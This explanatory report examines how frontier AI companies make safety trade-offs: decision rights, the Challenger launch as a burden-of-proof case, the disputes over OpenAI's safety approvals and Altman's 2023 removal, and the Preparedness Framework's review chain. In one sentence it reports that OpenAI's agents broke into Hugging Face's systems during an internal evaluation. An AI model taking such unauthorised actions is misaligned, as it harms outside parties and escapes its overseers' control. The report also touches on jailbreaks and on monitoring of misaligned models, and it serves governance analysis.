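# How frontier AI companies decide safety trade-offs between research, policy, product and engineering

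## Who takes part in a safety decision, and the kinds of authority they can hold

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before such a company trains a new model further, lets its own staff use it or sells access to it, somebody has to judge whether the model is safe enough. Caution usually involves a safety trade-off, a choice in which lowering a risk means giving up something else the company wants, such as a more useful product, an earlier release, revenue, or knowledge that only another experiment would bring. People from research, safety, policy, legal, product, engineering and security each see part of the question. They often disagree, and the evidence is seldom good enough to settle the disagreement.

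The companies publish policies that name committees and officers for these decisions, but the discussions among them rarely become public. When they do, the source is usually a journalist, a former employee or the company's own account of something that went wrong.

### What each function sees

| Function | Knows best | Earns credit for | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | How the team trained the model, and what it can almost do | New capabilities, fast experiments | What strangers will do with the result |
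| Safety | Tests for dangerous abilities, ways around the safeguards | Finding problems before release | What a refusal or a delay costs ordinary users |
| Policy and legal | Laws, past promises, what a regulator will ask | Keeping the company out of trouble | Harms that no law yet covers |
| Product | What users want and what rivals offer | Growth, and launches on time | Rare harms that vanish in an average |
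| Engineering | Load, cost, which safeguards run reliably | Speed, uptime, low bills | Whether a system that runs well ought to run |
| Security | Routes into and out of the company's systems | Breaches that never happen | Harm from uses the company permits |

The table is simplified, and its third column is based more on the nature of the jobs than on published evidence, because companies say little about how they set bonuses and promotions. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news report by 卜, describes a provision in OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for training runs that makes safety part of the performance reviews of the senior staff who lead a run. A company would probably not need such a rule if the ordinary rewards of the job already encouraged safety.

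It also matters who sits on a governance board. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades company policies, quotes one provider whose board consists of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. None of them represents research, product or engineering, so they depend on others for most of the technical facts. The paper gave the provider 90 percent for having a standing committee and zero for naming an owner for each risk.

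The same conflicts keep coming back, whoever sits at the table:

- Refusing too much or too little. A nurse asks how much of a common painkiller is fatal. A model that refuses is useless to the nurse, and a model that answers everyone will also answer somebody who means to take the dose.
- Testing time against a launch date. On Monday the testers find a new way around a safeguard and ask for two more weeks. The launch is on Thursday.
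- Monitoring against computing cost. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives a figure for this one: OpenAI's expanded monitoring added an estimated 20 percent to the inference compute under watch, meaning the computing that goes into running a model. The company could have spent that capacity on customers or experiments.
- Disclosure against legal exposure. An internal review finds that staff left a safeguard switched off for a week. Publishing the finding would help other companies avoid the mistake, and it would also help anyone who wants to sue.

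### From training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages. During research, staff train and test the model inside sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments that limit what it can reach. Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI's stated approach has been to train frontier models with no live internet access. During internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. During external deployment, people and organisations outside the company can use it. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. In the early stages, when nobody can be sure how the model will behave, the company relies on sandboxing and monitoring. Later it relies more on the model's trained behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system.

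A go/no-go decision, the final choice to proceed or hold back, can come at more points than those two borders. Managers may have to decide whether to start a reinforcement learning run (a stage of training that rewards the model for good results on tasks, often while it uses software tools) and whether to resume one after an incident. Later they decide whether to admit a few outside testers, whether to widen access, and whether to withdraw a model already on sale. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies' policies, found that developers typically planned tests during training, before deployment and after it.

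Outsiders know least about how companies start using a new model internally. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies often give their newest systems to their own staff first, under rules that are mostly not visible to outsiders. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, applies to models the company has deployed externally. It covers internal use only in some cases, and only for the risk that a model gets around the people overseeing it.

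At each of these points the reviewers follow roughly the same steps. They test the model against a capability threshold, which is a preset level of dangerous ability at which company policy calls for stronger protection. In OpenAI's framework, the top tier for cyberattacks includes a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The reviewers then consider the safeguards, the measures that reduce the risk, such as refusal training, monitoring, access limits and security. If the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, is too high, OpenAI commits to adding safeguards or not deploying the model. If it is acceptable, staff write down why, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate their reasoning.

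According to Ziosi and colleagues, crossing a threshold at Meta meant stopping development or release, while at Anthropic and OpenAI it triggers additional protections. They also find that developers often leave out a safety margin for tests that underestimate what a model can do. Each company sets its own thresholds, whereas in American aviation the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

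Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what other companies' models already impose. If three rivals already sell models with some worrying skill, a fourth adds little risk, and a product manager can fairly say so. But every company that follows can make the same argument, and the total risk may rise a good deal even though each addition looks small.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a specific activity is safe enough to proceed. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends it to building a system as well as releasing one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats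 a full safety case as a goal and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. Ziosi and colleagues worry that because a safety case cannot rule out dangers nobody has thought of, a well-made one may leave its readers more confident than they should be.

### Five kinds of authority

A decision right is the recognised authority to advise on, make, block or reverse a decision. The authority to stop work in an emergency should be considered separately, because it is usually held by different people and used on a different timescale.

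- To advise is to examine the evidence and recommend. Whoever decides may take the advice or leave it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has this role.
- To decide is to make the go/no-go choice and answer for it. At Anthropic the Responsible Scaling Officer shares final approval with the chief executive.
- To block is to hold a veto. The holder can keep a training run from going ahead but cannot order one. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, 卜 reports, each senior leader who reviews a safety case has a veto, and the reviewers include the chief scientist and the head of safety.
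- To reverse is to overturn a decision after someone else has made it, as a board might. This only works if the board hears in time, and some releases cannot be undone at all. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, everybody with a copy keeps it.
- To stop work in an emergency is to halt something already running, before anyone has established what is wrong. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity behind a serious alert if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Few committees could meet that fast, so this authority has to sit with people on duty.

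*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes that, for internal deployment, a team of staff should advise and a more independent board should make the final decision. Board members have less invested in the model, but they learn only what the team reports to them. The 1986 decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger went wrong in this way, when engineers' objections did not reach the senior NASA officials who made the final decision.

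### Burden of proof: the Challenger teleconference

The side with the burden of proof, whether it wants to proceed or to stop, must supply the evidence, and it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. No AI company has published a decision in enough detail to show this happening minute by minute, but the record of the space shuttle Challenger does. The shuttle was destroyed 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, killing everyone on board. The Presidential Commission that investigated questioned people on both sides of a long telephone conference held the night before the launch.

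The call was about the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints between segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas had damaged O-rings on several earlier flights. Forecasters expected temperatures well below freezing overnight, and engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, feared that cold, stiff rubber would take too long to seal the joints. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared it to trying to seal a crack with a brick instead of a sponge.

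At about 8:45 p.m., Thiokol staff in Utah spoke by phone with NASA managers at the Marshall and Kennedy space centres. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, presented the recommendation not to launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any previous flight. That flight, in January 1985, had shown the worst leak past a primary seal. Someone on the call objected that another flight had leaked at 75°F. Boisjoly was asked to quantify his concern and said he could not. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for NASA, rejected the reasoning. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by it, but that he would not recommend a launch over the contractor's objection.

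Hardy's remark left Thiokol with something close to a veto. Its managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Jerald Mason, the senior vice president, said they needed to make a management decision. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went over the evidence again with photographs and a sketch until they saw that they weren't persuading anyone. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision among themselves, and at about 11 o'clock one of them, Joe Kilminster, read NASA a recommendation to launch. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, nobody spoke.

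Lund later told the commission why he had changed his mind. Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening, he said, the roles switched without his noticing: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Boisjoly had felt the same reversal. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, saw that the engineers could not have provided such proof. Five of the joints held the next day, so a proof that all of them would fail would have been wrong.

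Mulloy also had reasonable arguments. NASA had no minimum launch temperature for the joints, and Thiokol was in effect proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. He also cited two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, but admitted when asked that neither used an actual joint. Witnesses disagreed about whether NASA had pressed Thiokol to reconsider. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at Kennedy, testified that NASA had asked for a reassessment, while Mulloy denied directing one. The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

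The people with the right to decide did not hear about the dispute. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, chose not to take it to the next level. When he and Mulloy telephoned the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, around 11:30 that night, they discussed the ships that would recover the boosters, and Mulloy did not mention the seals. Aldrich later testified that he had not known of Thiokol's objections, as did the launch director and the senior official at headquarters. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known.

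Statisticians later calculated the kind of number Boisjoly lacked. The chart under discussion that night showed only the seven flights with damaged O-rings, which formed a rough U shape with no obvious link to temperature. People had left out the flights without damage because they thought those flights were uninformative. Cherry, in *Challenger*, a University of Waterloo teaching sheet, reprints the opening of the 1989 paper in which Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley put them back. They applied logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no event, to data from 23 earlier launches. They calculated a probability of at least 13 percent that a joint would fail catastrophically at the launch temperature of 31°F. If the launch had waited for 60°F, the probability would have been at least 2 percent. Neither figure is precise, because both are lower bounds and the first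 is for a temperature 22 degrees below that of the coldest flight in the data.

Even so, the 13 percent figure shows why the burden of proof matters. It falls far short of proof that the motor would fail, which Lund thought he had to provide, but it would have ruled out the launch for anyone who had to show that it was safe. NASA was in any case unlikely to be persuaded by such a calculation. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) describes the agency's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis and quotes its former head of reliability as saying "Statistics don't count for anything".

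An AI company can assign the burden of proof in advance. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This puts the burden on whoever believes the model is still below the threshold. But the company also describes the finding as a holistic judgment on all the evidence, so the burden can still shift during a meeting, as it did in the Utah meeting.

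### Where the comparison with AI companies fails

Thiokol's engineers were worried about one type of failure in one part, a seal, and about one easily measured variable, temperature. They also had two dozen flights to learn from. A frontier model can do harm through cyberattacks, weapons advice, manipulation or its own unauthorised actions, and for the worst of these there is no series of past disasters from which to calculate a probability such as 13 percent. Testing a model is also less conclusive than testing a seal, because better prompting or tools may later bring out abilities that the testers missed.

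Delaying an AI release also differs from delaying a shuttle launch. NASA could have held Challenger for a warmer day, and everyone on the call understood that condition. An AI company that holds back a model often has no such clear condition to wait for, and its competitors carry on in the meantime. Unlike NASA, it can release a model to a few hundred users, watch what happens, and withdraw it. But the danger may come well before release. In July 2026, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

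The largest difference is probably in who could say no. Thiokol was a separate company that certified its hardware in writing, and Hardy would not go against it. At an AI company, the advisers, the people with vetoes and the chief executive are generally all paid by the company, and a safety team's refusal has only as much power as the company's own rules give it.

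## OpenAI, 2022–2024: disputed safety approvals and the board's removal of the chief executive

Microsoft, OpenAI's lead investor, wanted to build OpenAI's models into its products, and in 2021 the two companies set up a joint safety review process under a Deployment Safety Board (DSB). Insiders have since accused Microsoft of bypassing the DSB, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of misreporting what the DSB had decided or required. Much of the evidence came out years later, some of it in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against the company and Altman in 2024.

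### What the Deployment Safety Board had to approve

Microsoft described the board to the British government in a paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Microsoft and OpenAI had jointly defined capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or before anyone built it into a further product. Part of the review was to find out what the model could do. Staff from both companies prepared documents for the board on how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks. These covered adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and any outside evaluations the companies thought appropriate. According to Microsoft, several frontier models went through this process, including GPT-4.

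Microsoft then ran a separate review of the product rather than the model. For Bing Chat, a search assistant that ran partly on GPT-4, it examined the assistant as people would use it, with its content filters, links to sources and cap on conversation length.

Neither partner on a joint board can simply overrule the other, which seems to make it a stronger check than a committee inside one company. But OpenAI and Microsoft both wanted the models released, and Microsoft doesn't explain in its description what would happen to a team that released a model without asking the board.

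### The test in India

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India in late 2022 without the joint board's approval, and Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors.

Some evidence of the test was public early on. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* describes a chatbot called "Sidney" that Microsoft was testing in November 2022, about three months before it announced the new Bing. Users had already run into problems like those that later led Microsoft to limit Bing Chat to five turns per conversation. This evidence doesn't show which model produced Sidney's answers.

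In June 2024, after the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described the test to the New York Times, Microsoft at first denied that it had used any OpenAI model. It then corrected itself, saying that the test had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the joint board had not reviewed it beforehand. The missing approval is therefore no longer much in dispute, but it is harder to establish what Altman knew and when he should have told the directors.

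### Three features of GPT-4

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* also reports that Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

The claim is about what Toner found out, so it presumably came from her or somebody she told. Such a mistake could happen innocently if a reviewer said a feature looked fine before the board had formally considered it, and a busy executive reported that as approval. Neither company has published the board's minutes, which would show whether and when it approved the other two features.

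### Whether the lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo

Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer when the company developed GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. In a video deposition that the court heard in May 2026, she testified under oath that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared the model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026).

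The same episode evidently appears in a 52-page memo that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, wrote for the board in 2023. One section was titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Jason is Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer. Sutskever answered questions about the memo under oath on 1 October 2025, and a partial transcript, *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, is public.

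Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked Sutskever how he knew. All the screenshots in that section had come from Murati, and Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the joint board, or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said, although he had thought at the time that he did. He had learned nothing since that changed his view of the matter, but he said he had learned the importance of firsthand knowledge.

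Murati has firsthand knowledge of what Altman told her but not of what Kwon told Altman, which is the fact in dispute. Even if Altman did misstate the lawyers' view, that would not show that the model was released without review.

In its wider defense against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI argued that he was mainly trying to undermine a competitor of his own AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman testified that Musk had wanted both to profit from OpenAI and to control it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Both accusations may be true, but neither is evidence about the disputed safety approvals. The jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's turn from a nonprofit into a profit-making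 business, so the verdict did not settle the dispute over the approvals.

### November 2023: a board uses its power

On paper, OpenAI's directors held about as much power as a board can have. They governed the nonprofit that controlled the commercial company, and Microsoft had no seat on the board. They could dismiss the chief executive. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, written in the days after the firing, notes that the company's charter also let them halt its work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work.

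Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. He testified that he waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened when several directors left in quick succession. The six remaining directors were Altman, Greg Brockman, Sutskever, and the independent directors Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence. He sent them the memo by a form of disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

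At noon on Friday 17 November, Sutskever asked Altman to join a video call, and the directors told him he was fired. They also removed Brockman, who was not on the call, as chairman, but meant to keep him on staff. Brockman resigned within hours and three senior scientists followed, according to Fortune (2023). The board's only public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it.

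Altman's removal lasted less than a week. The directors legally needed nobody's consent to remove him, but they could not run the company without its staff. Microsoft had offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to go with them, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof of alleged Altman dishonesty* (2026), he spent most of that weekend off the internet and did not know at first about Microsoft's offer.

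The directors had also failed to win over Murati, who had supplied most of the memo's screenshots and whom they made interim chief executive. She testified that she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes her as saying that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Fortune (2026) reports that she replied "Sam this is very bad" when Altman texted her to ask whether things were moving in a good or a bad direction.

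The executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that letting this happen would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner answered that it would be consistent. Her position was defensible in principle, since the board's duty was to the mission and a safety board that can never let the company fail has given up its strongest threat. Sutskever could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but he did not think these were extreme enough. That same weekend, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed it and the others were more supportive, but the talks ended quickly over practical obstacles that Anthropic had raised.

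Sutskever then said he regretted his part and voted to reinstate Altman. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had removed him resigned.

#### Why the board did it

The directors have always said they removed Altman over his honesty. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without telling it. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she is not a disinterested witness, but on this point she and Toner agree.

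The investor Khosla, in *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, blamed the firing on misplaced worry about existential risk. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, calls the popular version of that story false and thinks Altman's allies largely spread it. According to a Reuters report from the week of the crisis, researchers warned the board of an AI breakthrough shortly before the firing. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, cite the report in a letter to Altman. Eddy asked Sutskever about another possible factor, an October 2023 article in which Toner had criticised OpenAI. Sutskever remembered the article as praising Anthropic, and he had at one point supported asking Toner to leave the board.

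The law firm WilmerHale investigated the removal for a committee of new directors. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion and had removed the chief executive because of a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety.

The explanation that the board removed Altman over his honesty has the best evidence behind it, because several people have given it under oath. Most of the memo's known examples are about management, such as Altman giving two researchers conflicting accounts of how the company would be run. But trust and safety were less separate than OpenAI suggests. The directors took no part in the joint board's reviews, so they depended on Altman for accounts of them. Once they stopped believing him about the approvals, they had a safety problem too, regardless of their view of any particular model.

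### The computing promised to Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, led it. OpenAI promised to give the team, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then.

The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by the summer of 2023, so the team's share of the total would shrink as the company bought more. It also set no schedule. An even split would have given the team 5 percent of the 2023 amount each year, but a manager could have provided almost nothing for three years and still claimed to be on course.

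Leike resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Within days, Jeremy Kahn of Fortune cited unnamed people familiar with the team as saying that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests and that its allocation never came close to 20 percent. Altman publicly agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. He did not dispute the complaint or give a figure for the team's allocation. OpenAI moved the team's work to other parts of the company.

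Outsiders can't say whether OpenAI broke its promise or was slow to keep it, because they don't know how many chip-hours the team received. Leike could ask for chips, but he had no authority to enforce the promise because others decided who got them. His only other option was to leave and say why.

### A week to test GPT-4o

Leike resigned days after OpenAI's 13 May 2024 launch of GPT-4o, a faster model that could also handle speech and images. The Decoder relays a report that OpenAI had compressed the model's safety testing into one week. Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* cites sources who said the company sent the invitations before the safety team began its tests.

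An OpenAI spokesman acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that the company had cut corners. The Sun Journal paraphrases a company representative as saying that the preparedness team, which tests for severe risks, had the full support of top executives.

A week may be enough if the tests are ready and the model resembles one the team already knows. Companies also plan launches in advance. The invitations suggest that managers expected a good result, but they don't prove that OpenAI would have ignored a bad one. A tester who found something ambiguous on the fifth day would have had to argue for cancelling an event and so carried the burden of proof, as Thiokol's engineers did.

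OpenAI had introduced its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks, in December 2023. A week after the launch, it said that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed reports on a model's capabilities before deployment. Later that month, its board formed a Safety and Security Committee.

### Approval that depends on reports from below

In the disputes of 2022 and 2023, the people who were supposed to oversee a decision learned about it from somebody with an interest in shipping the product. Altman told OpenAI's directors what the joint board had approved, and told Murati what the lawyers thought. The joint board had to rely on Microsoft to give notice before starting a test. If any of these reports were false or careless, it would do as much damage as a bad decision and be harder to notice, because the formal procedure would appear to have worked.

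Two of the cases would have been easy to check. The joint board could have sent its decisions in writing directly to the directors instead of through the chief executive. A signed sentence from Kwon would have shown whether the lawyers had granted an exemption for GPT-4 Turbo. The India test would have been harder to catch because no one had requested an approval that could be checked. Microsoft would have needed a technical control that kept a model from users until the joint board approved it.

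The directors' attempt to correct matters had the same weakness. Sutskever's memo named several people the board might want to talk to, but he did not speak to them himself and knew of no other director who had. He thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. The directors worked in secret because they feared what Altman would do if he found out. As a result, they had collected their evidence mostly through one person, and when the staff and Murati herself asked for it that weekend, they had little they could show.

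## OpenAI's decision chain: advisory group, chief executive, board committee

OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, the month after its directors dismissed Altman and had to reinstate him. The latest version known to be public is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025. Under this version, a Safety Advisory Group (SAG) of leaders from several functions at the company reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive decides, and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the decision.

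The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of AI capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research).

### One model's path to release

OpenAI must first establish whether the framework applies. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and any agent that only staff will use if it is a substantial advance. It also covers a significant change to an existing product, such as letting customers retrain the model, if the change makes the earlier reports out of date. It doesn't cover small updates unless they bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability. The SAG makes the final decision in doubtful cases.

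Staff then run automated tests, having decided in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a capability threshold. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses, on its highest settings and with the best tools available, because a determined attacker would get as close to that setup as possible. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The results go to the SAG in a Capabilities Report.

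The SAG can determine whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack exercise by human experts. It considers how sound the tests were as well as the scores, so a high score alone isn't enough to conclude that the model has crossed a threshold.

If the SAG determines that the model has reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model could reach this threshold by being able to attack reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish without help. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards during development as well as before release, and it must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard.

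Staff describe the protections in a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, the residual risk and any weaknesses in the information. For this model, the report would have to cover both a criminal using it and the model attacking somebody on its own. To address criminal use, staff could argue that the model refuses to help and withstands jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals), that monitoring would catch the criminal in time, or that only trusted customers will have access. They could support the monitoring argument with the number of accounts a tester managed to open without detection.

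With both reports in hand, and a review of what other companies have already released, the SAG can come to one of three findings:

- It is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and recommends release.
- It wants further evaluation of how well the safeguards work.
- It finds the safeguards insufficient, and recommends better ones or different conditions for the release.

The list doesn't include a flat refusal. OpenAI also asks the SAG to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. This is sensible for most models, because a narrower release may remove most of the danger with little disruption. But if no adequate safeguard exists, the group would have to recommend a delay by setting a condition that nobody can yet meet.

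The recommendation goes to "Leadership", OpenAI's term for the chief executive or someone he designates. That person makes the go/no-go decision, accepts any residual risk on the company's behalf, and decides how much staff and money go into the safeguards.

OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the risk, and the SAG is responsible for assessing whether it has. But Leadership can reject the SAG's recommendation. If the SAG found the safeguards insufficient and Altman released the model anyway, he would still be following the procedure, but he would keep the promise only if he had concluded on his own authority that the SAG was wrong.

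The public might not find out if an executive overrules the SAG. OpenAI commits to publishing its reasoning for major releases, but does not commit to publishing the SAG's recommendation. Employees can request a summary of that recommendation, except where the information is highly sensitive. Because OpenAI's staff proved more powerful than its directors in November 2023, an executive who overrules the group has to consider that staff may learn of it.

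Finally, the SSC can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse the decision or order a different course. Nothing in the framework automatically triggers a review, and it sets no waiting period between the chief executive's decision and the launch, so the directors may object only after the launch.

### Who controls the advisory group

Leadership appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and can reappoint them. It also appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. OpenAI expects the role of chair to rotate. Leadership can decide without the SAG's participation, so the group cannot block a decision by prolonging debate (OpenAI writes that it "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'").

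Some of this arrangement is justified. A committee that could delay a release indefinitely would hold a veto without being accountable for using it. Some decisions also can't wait for a meeting, although the framework already has a fast track for urgent reports. The chief executive, who is accountable for the outcome, can reasonably expect to choose his advisers.

The same rules would also let a chief executive weaken the group. He could decline to reappoint a member who objects often, or choose a chair who will settle a split in favour of release. If he expected unwelcome advice, he could decide before the group met. Outsiders seldom learn what the SAG recommended, so they can't tell whether any of this has happened.

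Outsiders also know little about the SAG's membership. OpenAI describes the SAG in the framework as a group of "OpenAI leaders", while *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement published the same day, calls it a team of "internal safety leaders". A group of safety specialists would probably give different advice from one that included the head of product. Neither document lists the members.

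The SAG has more freedom early in the process. It approves the threat models, which describe how a severe harm could happen and which OpenAI uses to derive its thresholds. It also decides whether the framework covers doubtful cases. That decision can matter more than any later recommendation, because if the SAG wrongly excludes an update, nobody has to write either report and the chief executive gets no recommendation to accept or reject.

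### What changed after December 2023

The first version, which OpenAI (2023) labelled a beta, included both the chief executive's final say and the filibuster clause, but much of what surrounded them has since changed.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing the SAG | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
| Running the tests | The preparedness team | OpenAI names no team |
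| Informing the board | A monthly report, plus documents the board need not ask for | The SSC has "visibility into processes" and can require reports |
| Condition for release | Risk after safeguards is "medium" or lower | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors examine test results and safeguards | Outsiders test when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and they are available |
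| Safety drills | At least yearly, as a recommended minimum | No longer a priority |
| Rivals with weaker safeguards | No provision | OpenAI may lower its own, on conditions |

The new condition for release has a reasonable technical explanation. Under the 2023 version, staff measured the remaining risk by rerunning the tests on the model with its safeguards in place, an approach OpenAI now calls flawed. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will do badly on such a test even if a simple trick would restore the ability. Examining each safeguard separately should reveal more. The older rule did tie the decision to a written scale, though OpenAI admitted that its levels were speculative. The new standard, "sufficiently minimize," has no such scale, so the decision depends more on the judgment of the SAG and the chief executive.

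Telling the board less is harder to justify on technical grounds. An automatic monthly report might have kept the directors from being surprised by ChatGPT in 2022. Under the newer text, directors can still demand any information they want, but they have to know there is something to ask about. OpenAI says in its list of key changes that it clarified the governance process, but the list does not mention the monthly report or the board's part in appointing the SAG.

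OpenAI also tightened some of its rules. Under the 2023 rules, a model would reach the Critical level for cyberattacks if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects", which hardly any conceivable model could do. The 2025 threshold requires this only for many well-defended critical systems, so a model would reach it sooner. OpenAI also began requiring protection against a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) before large-scale internal use of any model rated High for cybersecurity.

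OpenAI tracked persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in 2023 but removed it in 2025. The company now handles it through its rules for model behaviour and product use, and the SAG no longer has to consider it before a release. In May 2026, OpenAI brought back part of the subject for legal reasons by including "harmful manipulation" in its Frontier Governance Framework. It calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. The Frontier Governance Framework's definition of systemic risk includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so an accident could easily fall under it and still be far too small for the Preparedness Framework.

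### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

The marginal-risk clause applies when another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in the same area, on three conditions:

- OpenAI assesses that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
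- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The argument for the clause is clearest in cybersecurity. If criminals can already get a capable, unguarded model elsewhere, OpenAI's refusals do little to stop them but still hinder the people who defend hospitals and banks.

OpenAI wrote the third condition to avoid a race to the bottom. The condition slows such a race but may not prevent it, because OpenAI's safeguards now need to be only slightly stronger than those of the least careful capable developer. If that developer cuts its safeguards again, OpenAI may follow. The first condition ought to stop this, but it requires OpenAI to estimate how much harm its own model would add when the other developer's model is already available. OpenAI would make that estimate itself, while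 losing customers to a less restricted product.

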